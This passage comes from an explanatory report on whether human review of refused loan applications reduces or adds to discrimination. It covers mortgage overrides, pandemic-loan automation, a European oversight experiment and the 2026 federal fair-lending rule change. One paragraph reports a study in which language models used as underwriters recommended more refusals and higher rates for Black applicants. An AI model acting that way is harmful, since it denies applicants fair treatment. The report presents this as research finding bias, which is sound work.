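Those examples may not represent refused applicants. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) describes a default model built from the transactions of 129,789 customers of Nykredit, a Danish lender, and evaluated on data from 177,338 borrowers in later years. Everyone in the original sample already had a loan and at least a year's history of repaying it. A model like this could help Nykredit spot existing borrowers who are in trouble, but it is not based on direct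 evidence about people the lender refused. Ana's lender also has no access to her bank account unless she agrees to share it.

### The untested case of a refused consumer who asks

None of these studies tested reviews that refused consumers had requested. Costello and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied business credit, and the researchers who used Prosper's data studied peer lending. Jansen and colleagues and Khoei studied ordinary car loans, but they compared first decisions rather than decisions made after refused applicants had sent in new evidence.

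People who ask for a review may differ from all of these groups. They know the lender has refused them, and often why, so they can choose evidence that addresses the stated reason. That should help honest applicants like Ana, but it also helps dishonest ones prepare a suitable story. The reviewer knows that the model's result was unfavourable, and may rely on it too much or feel a need to justify the review by finding something the model left out.

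Most of the studies also measure repayment only among people who got a loan, which can make human judgement look better than it is. Iyer and colleagues could check for this in one test because they also had the hidden credit scores of unsuccessful applicants. Using only funded loans, they estimated that lenders had inferred 39% of the difference in creditworthiness between people in the same credit category. Correcting for the missing applicants lowered the estimate to 33%.

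European appeals schemes for businesses publish how many refusals were overturned, but not how many of the resulting loans were repaid, so their results don't show whether reviewers predict repayment better than models. Colorado's lenders could start collecting that evidence in 2027. A lender that approved several hundred people after review and recorded who repaid could check whether the group's default rate was below the lender's break-even point, which is 9.1% for Ana's lender. The state's rules require lenders to keep records of each review, but not to track the loans afterwards or publish the results.

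## Does human review reduce discrimination in lending or add to it?

A reviewer could predict repayment well on average and still favor some groups of applicants. The evidence, mostly from US mortgages and pandemic business loans, suggests that human discretion adds some discrimination. Software removes that discretion but keeps any unfairness in its data or rules. Nobody seems to have tested the kind of review Ana would ask for.

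US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. For example, an analyst might accept a White applicant's hospital bill but doubt an identical one from a Black applicant. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms a protected group more than others, without a good business reason. A lender might do this by refusing everyone who had recently moved, if Black applicants moved more often and moving had little to do with repayment.

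### The lenders' case against discretion

The lenders' association AFSA objected to Colorado's draft rules in September 2026 partly on grounds of fairness. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A lender can test a model for disparate impact and keep monitoring it.
2. The model treats applicants with the same data in the same way.
3. Colorado wants a reviewer who does not default to the model's output, which amounts to "unstructured human discretion".
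4. Discretion of that kind is a well-known source of disparate treatment.
5. Encouraging people to override tested models would therefore make lending less consistent and harder to audit.

The third step is the weakest, because a reviewer can depart from a model and still follow written standards, as underwriters of FHA mortgages do. AFSA also warns of "routine, live human override", but a Colorado lender has to review only refusals that applicants challenge, so the model would still determine the outcome of most applications.

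A consistent model can still be unfair. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson examine whether credit scores themselves contribute to gaps between groups. One possible cause is noise, meaning that scores reflect true risk less accurately for some people than for others.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from people with long credit records and 1,000 from people with short ones, and 800 in each group would repay. The model correctly classifies 90% of the good payers with long records but only 75% of those with short records. The lender then wrongly refuses 80 people with long records and 200 with short ones, although it applies the same model and cutoff to everyone. If one racial group tends to have shorter records, its members will be wrongly refused more often.

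A reviewer who looked at payslips and rent receipts could correct some mistaken refusals. Human review could therefore reduce disparities even if reviewers were slightly less consistent than the model.

### When mortgage lenders overrule the software

Most US mortgage applications go through software run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA, which buy or insure most of the loans. The software recommends whether to approve each application and can't use the applicant's race or neighbourhood. The lender's underwriter then makes the final decision. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compares the software's recommendations with underwriters' decisions, using confidential data on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019.

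Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White ones. The gap shrinks as the comparison becomes more alike:

| Applicants compared | Black–White gap in refusals, in percentage points | Hispanic–White gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| All applicants | 9 | 3.1 |
| Those with the same software recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Those also alike in credit score, debts, income, loan and lender | 2 | 1 |

Bhutta and colleagues estimate that if lenders had followed the software's recommendations, the Black–White gap would still have been about nine points. Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average, as well as lower incomes and higher debts relative to income. Some of those differences may result from earlier discrimination, for example by employers, which a model that ignores race can't undo.

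The remaining two points, which matter more for human review, appear in the lenders' overrides of the software. Lenders were more likely to refuse a Black applicant whom the software had recommended, and more likely to approve a White applicant whom it hadn't. The researchers mention that an underwriter may overlook a blemish in a credit history if the applicant can explain it. Ana wants this kind of override, but it could produce a racial gap if underwriters believed some people's explanations more readily than others'.

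Discrimination doesn't explain all of the two-point gap, though. Among applicants who looked alike in the data, the software recommended Black applicants slightly less often. Since it can't use race, its recommendations must reflect risks missing from the researchers' data, such as low savings. The gap was also close to zero at the least strict lenders and larger at stricter ones, which suggests strict lenders were reacting to the same missing facts. This explanation is less convincing for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the software showed almost no unexplained gap for them.

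Munnell and colleagues found an unexplained gap of about eight points in the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall in this gap since then mainly to better compliance with fair lending law. They warn that discrimination might become more common again if enforcement weakened.

Earlier research found a clearer advantage for software. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable White ones, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. But minority borrowers paid more for their loans even when an algorithm made the decision, so a lender can remove bias from its approvals and still have it in its prices.

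### The last week of the month

Bhutta and colleagues could not watch underwriters at work, but *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026) studies underwriters' behaviour indirectly. Mortgage applications arrive steadily throughout the month, but about half of all loans close in its final week. At the start of the month, Black applicants' approval rate is 2.4 percentage points lower than the data can explain. By the end of the month, the gap is roughly zero.

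A gap of 2.4 points is about what an applicant would gain from a credit score 25 points higher. Black applicants' creditworthiness is unlikely to rise by that much every month and then fall back at the start of the next.

The most likely explanation is pressure on loan officers, the staff who guide applicants through the process. *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination* (Giacoletti and Heimer, 2021), an earlier version of the research, describes monthly quotas that leave officers less room for subjective judgement as the deadline approaches. The 2026 version relies on indirect evidence because few employment contracts are public. The gap narrowed by 3 to 3.3 points among officers who had recently lent less than their colleagues, and by a similar amount at firms less likely to keep poor performers.

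Borrowers may also prefer to close at the end of the month because closing then reduces the interest they pay in advance. The data record when loans closed but not when lenders approved them, so this preference could distort the results. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' own reasons explain less than half of the narrowing, and probably about a quarter.

Officers can produce this pattern without disliking Black applicants. In a survey, Black borrowers reported more trouble during the process, such as refiling paperwork and resolving credit errors, even after the researchers adjusted for financial differences. Officers may make the effort to fix such problems only when they need another loan to meet a target. Loans to Black borrowers in the final week were also relatively less likely to default, which suggests that lenders were turning away good customers earlier in the month.

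The same could happen in a review. One reviewer might phone Ana to ask for a missing payslip, while another might leave her file incomplete and uphold the refusal. Both could record accurate reasons, but the records would not show that the second reviewer didn't call her. Tying reviewers' pay to the number of approvals might encourage them to call, but as other lenders have found, it would also encourage them to approve bad loans.

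### Pandemic loans without credit risk

When lenders treat two groups differently, it is usually hard to tell bias from a reasonable judgement about risk. The Paycheck Protection Program, which lent more than $800 billion to small US businesses from 2020, largely removed that problem. The government guaranteed the loans in full, set their size as a fixed share of payroll, and paid private lenders to make them. At first, lenders had far more applications than they could handle, so they had to choose which to process.

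Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated the race of business owners from their names and locations. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the loans made by highly automated online lenders, compared with 3.3% of those made by small banks.

That comparison could partly reflect where people applied, so the researchers also studied small banks that automated their processing during the programme. Automation raised the share of these banks' loans that went to Black-owned firms by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, relative to similar banks that didn't automate. Some of the increase came from smaller loans and lending in new areas, but 4.3 points remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

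The best test used about 280,000 completed applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, sent to lenders more or less at random. Applicants could not choose the lenders.

| Where Lendio sent the application | Black-owned firms' chance of a loan from that lender, compared with other firms |
|---|---:|
| Automated online lender | No difference |
| Conventional lender | 3.9 percentage points lower |

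Howell and colleagues also found that automation made more difference in areas with more racial hostility, which they measured with data such as racist Google searches. This finding and the absence of credit risk suggest that bias by bank staff was part of the cause. But survey data on the same programme show similar approval gaps at banks and online lenders on average, perhaps because automated lenders gave Black owners less help with a complicated application.

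The banks automated tasks such as checking payroll, but not the assessment of risk. The results are therefore good evidence that overloaded staff can divide their attention unfairly, but they don't show that a scoring model is fairer than a person at judging who will repay. A lender could apply this to reviews by having software queue requests in order of arrival, so that no employee chooses whose request to read first.

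### Do overseers correct a biased recommendation?

Supporters of human review often assume that a person will notice and correct a model's discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested that assumption with 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

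The researchers first lent 528 members of the public a small sum that tripled in value, and each person chose how much of the proceeds to pay back. The researchers then trained two models to predict who would repay well. The "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

Each banker saw 12 pairs of borrowers, chose one from each pair to lend to, and earned money based on how much a chosen borrower repaid. The human resources staff did a similar hiring task. About a third of participants had no AI advice, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on that model could lead them to discriminate.

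| Advice | Effect on choices between men and women |
|---|---|
| None | Participants favoured women |
| Fair model | No gender bias |
| Generic model, which favoured men | Participants favoured men |

The generic model also biased participants against Italian applicants. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, despite the warning. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Participants' own preferences affected their choices as much with AI advice as without it.

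Participants often departed from the model's advice. Even when the advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The advice still shifted their choices, so Colorado's ban on defaulting to a system's output might not have helped. In interviews, participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness.

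Unlike in Ana's case, participants in the experiment compared strangers in pairs, had only a few euros at stake, and never received a letter or a hospital bill. A reviewer with new evidence has a better reason to depart from the model. But the results count against relying on an analyst to spot a discriminatory model from individual files, because a woman's lower grade looks like an ordinary difference in risk until someone compares many files.

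### Language models as underwriters

A language model that read Ana's letter could add its own biases. Bowen and colleagues at Lehigh University gave leading commercial language models loan applications that were identical except for the applicant's race. The models consistently recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants, according to *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024). The researchers found that simply telling the models to make unbiased decisions greatly reduced this bias.

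Companies have replaced those models several times since 2024, so the size of the bias they showed is a poor guide to the bias in current models. The method is still useful because a lender can run the same thousand letters through a model twice, changing only the names, and count the differences. A lender can't easily test an analyst this way, because the analyst would remember the first version.

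Telling a model to ignore race may also work less well on letters than on application forms. The model can ignore a box marked "race", but a letter might reveal the writer's background through a name, a neighbourhood, a church or a second language. The model may not treat those details as racial information, and human readers pick up the same hints.

### What federal law now forbids

A CFPB rule published on 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* confirms. Regulation B had referred since 1977 to the test, which allowed people to prove discrimination from a policy's results without proving that the lender intended it. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.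 NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the change to an executive order of April 2025 that told agencies to stop using disparate impact.

Disparate treatment is still illegal, so the lender would break the law if Ana's reviewer rejected her explanation because of her race. But if the lender's model refused more Black applicants because of a factor that didn't predict repayment, the CFPB would no longer object under ECOA unless the lender intended to discriminate. Lenders therefore now have a legal reason to prefer models to people, whether or not the models are fairer.

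The change also weakens AFSA's argument. AFSA points out that lenders can test models for disparate impact, but federal regulators now give car lenders much less reason to do so. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015.

The rule may not last. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn it. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such lawsuit. In a dispute between a borrower and a lender, a court could also interpret ECOA differently from the CFPB.

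States can enforce their own laws in the meantime. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders to consider race, which federal law forbids, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

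### Bias that passes from staff to software

Massachusetts had already used state law against a lender that combined models with human judgement. In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general. These included allegations that a model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that a company rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

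The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its staff and had not tested the models for disparate impact. Earnest settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Both human underwriters and models can discriminate. A model trained to imitate underwriters can learn their prejudices and apply them consistently. Training a model on whether borrowers repaid avoids some of that problem, but if underwriters used to refuse creditworthy Black applicants, the repayment records will contain too few of them for the model to learn from.

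Lenders might want to train the model on reviewers' decisions so that it learns which explanations matter. If reviewers had believed some groups more readily than others, this would spread their bias to people who never asked for a review.

### How bank examiners treat overrides

The FDIC warns that overrides can cause losses, and examiners also worry that they may be unfair. The warning signs in the fair lending procedures that US banking regulators published jointly in 2009 include a high rate of overrides, unclear guidance on when staff may make exceptions, and files that don't record the reasons.

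Approving Ana at 618 would be a low-side override, an approval below the cutoff, while a high-side override is a refusal of someone who passed. Either can involve disparate treatment, so the CFPB's retreat from disparate impact is no reason for examiners to ignore them. The procedures don't ban overrides, and a bank with written criteria and good records should be able to defend an approval like Ana's if it would do the same for others in her position.

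Examiners can look for bias by comparing override rates, but they need enough cases. Suppose reviewers approve 30 of 200 White applicants who ask for review (15%) and 14 of 200 Black applicants (7%). If the reviewers treated both groups alike, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The car lender in the earlier example reviews only 145 refusals. If it approved 15 of 100 White applicants and 3 of 45 Black applicants, the gap would be about as wide, but it would arise by chance about one time in six.

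Regulation B generally forbids car lenders to ask applicants about race. They would have to estimate it from names and addresses, as Howell and colleagues did, and errors in the estimates would make bias harder to detect. Ana's lender is a finance company overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates companies but, unlike bank regulators, doesn't regularly send in examiners.

### Who would ask for a review?

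Even fair reviewers could widen the gap between groups if some people were much more likely to ask for a review. No lender or regulator seems to publish figures on who asks, whether by income, education or language.

In the earlier example, the model wrongly refused 80 good payers with long credit records and 200 with short ones, a gap of 120. Suppose that 20% of those with long records ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects every mistake.

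| Share of wrongly refused people with short records who ask | Mistakes corrected, long records | Mistakes corrected, short records | Remaining gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 16 | 40 | 96 |
| 8% | 16 | 16 | 120 |
| 5% | 16 | 10 | 126 |

The human review helps people with short credit records more than other applicants if both groups request it at the same rate, because the model makes more mistakes about people with short records. It widens the gap between the two groups only if fewer than 8% of people with short records request it.

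Some groups may be less likely than others to request a review. The study of public services in the US and India found that fear and a lack of legal knowledge stopped some people from challenging refusals. Black mortgage borrowers have more trouble with paperwork, which suggests that requiring documents could also discourage some groups more than others. According to AFSA, Colorado's August draft required notices only in the languages a business ordinarily uses, so a borrower who speaks little English might be unable to read the notice explaining the right to review.

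Lenders could reduce the problem by choosing some refusals for review themselves, such as those of applicants with short credit records or scores just below the cutoff. That would help people who never ask for a review, though the reviewer would have less information without a letter from the applicant.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a longer report on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommend guidelines on when to override, a way for staff to justify overrides, and monitoring of the results. These are sensible proposals, but the experiment didn't test any of them. The measures that researchers have tested mostly change the software or the process around the reviewer:

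| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Written criteria for overrides | Examiners look for them, and overseers in the European experiment wanted them, but these studies didn't test them |
| Recorded reasons | Recommended by Gaudeul and colleagues, but not tested in their experiment |
| Comparing outcomes by group | Can reveal bias if there are enough cases, but doesn't prevent it |
| Leaving gender and nationality out of the model | Removed gender bias but not nationality bias in the European experiment |
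| Automating the processing of applications | Raised lending to Black-owned firms in the pandemic programme |
| Telling a language model to be unbiased | Worked in the Lehigh experiment, with models that are now old |

Another option is to hide the applicant's name, sex and nationality from the reviewer. Participants in the European experiment saw gender and nationality even when the fair model ignored them, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if those details had been hidden. Hospital bills and payslips carry names, but a different employee could black out the names before the reviewer saw the documents. Ana and the reviewer couldn't talk by phone, though some applicants value a call and one might help her explain what happened.

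Written criteria could also be unfair. A lender might accept hospital bills as proof of illness but not a letter from an employer, which would disadvantage people who stayed at home because they couldn't afford treatment. The criteria would at least apply to everyone, and the lender could test them for disparate impact much as it tests a model.

Any of this checking would require records. AFSA asked Colorado to accept lenders' existing business records instead of requiring new ones for each review. That is reasonable if the existing records show what evidence the applicant sent and why the reviewer accepted or rejected it. If they show only the result, an auditor could not tell whether two people with the same hospital bills got different answers. AFSA had a stronger case when it objected to a passage in the draft that treated a complete reversal as a sign of meaningful review. A reviewer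 who reversed refusals mainly for applicants of one race would still do well by that measure.
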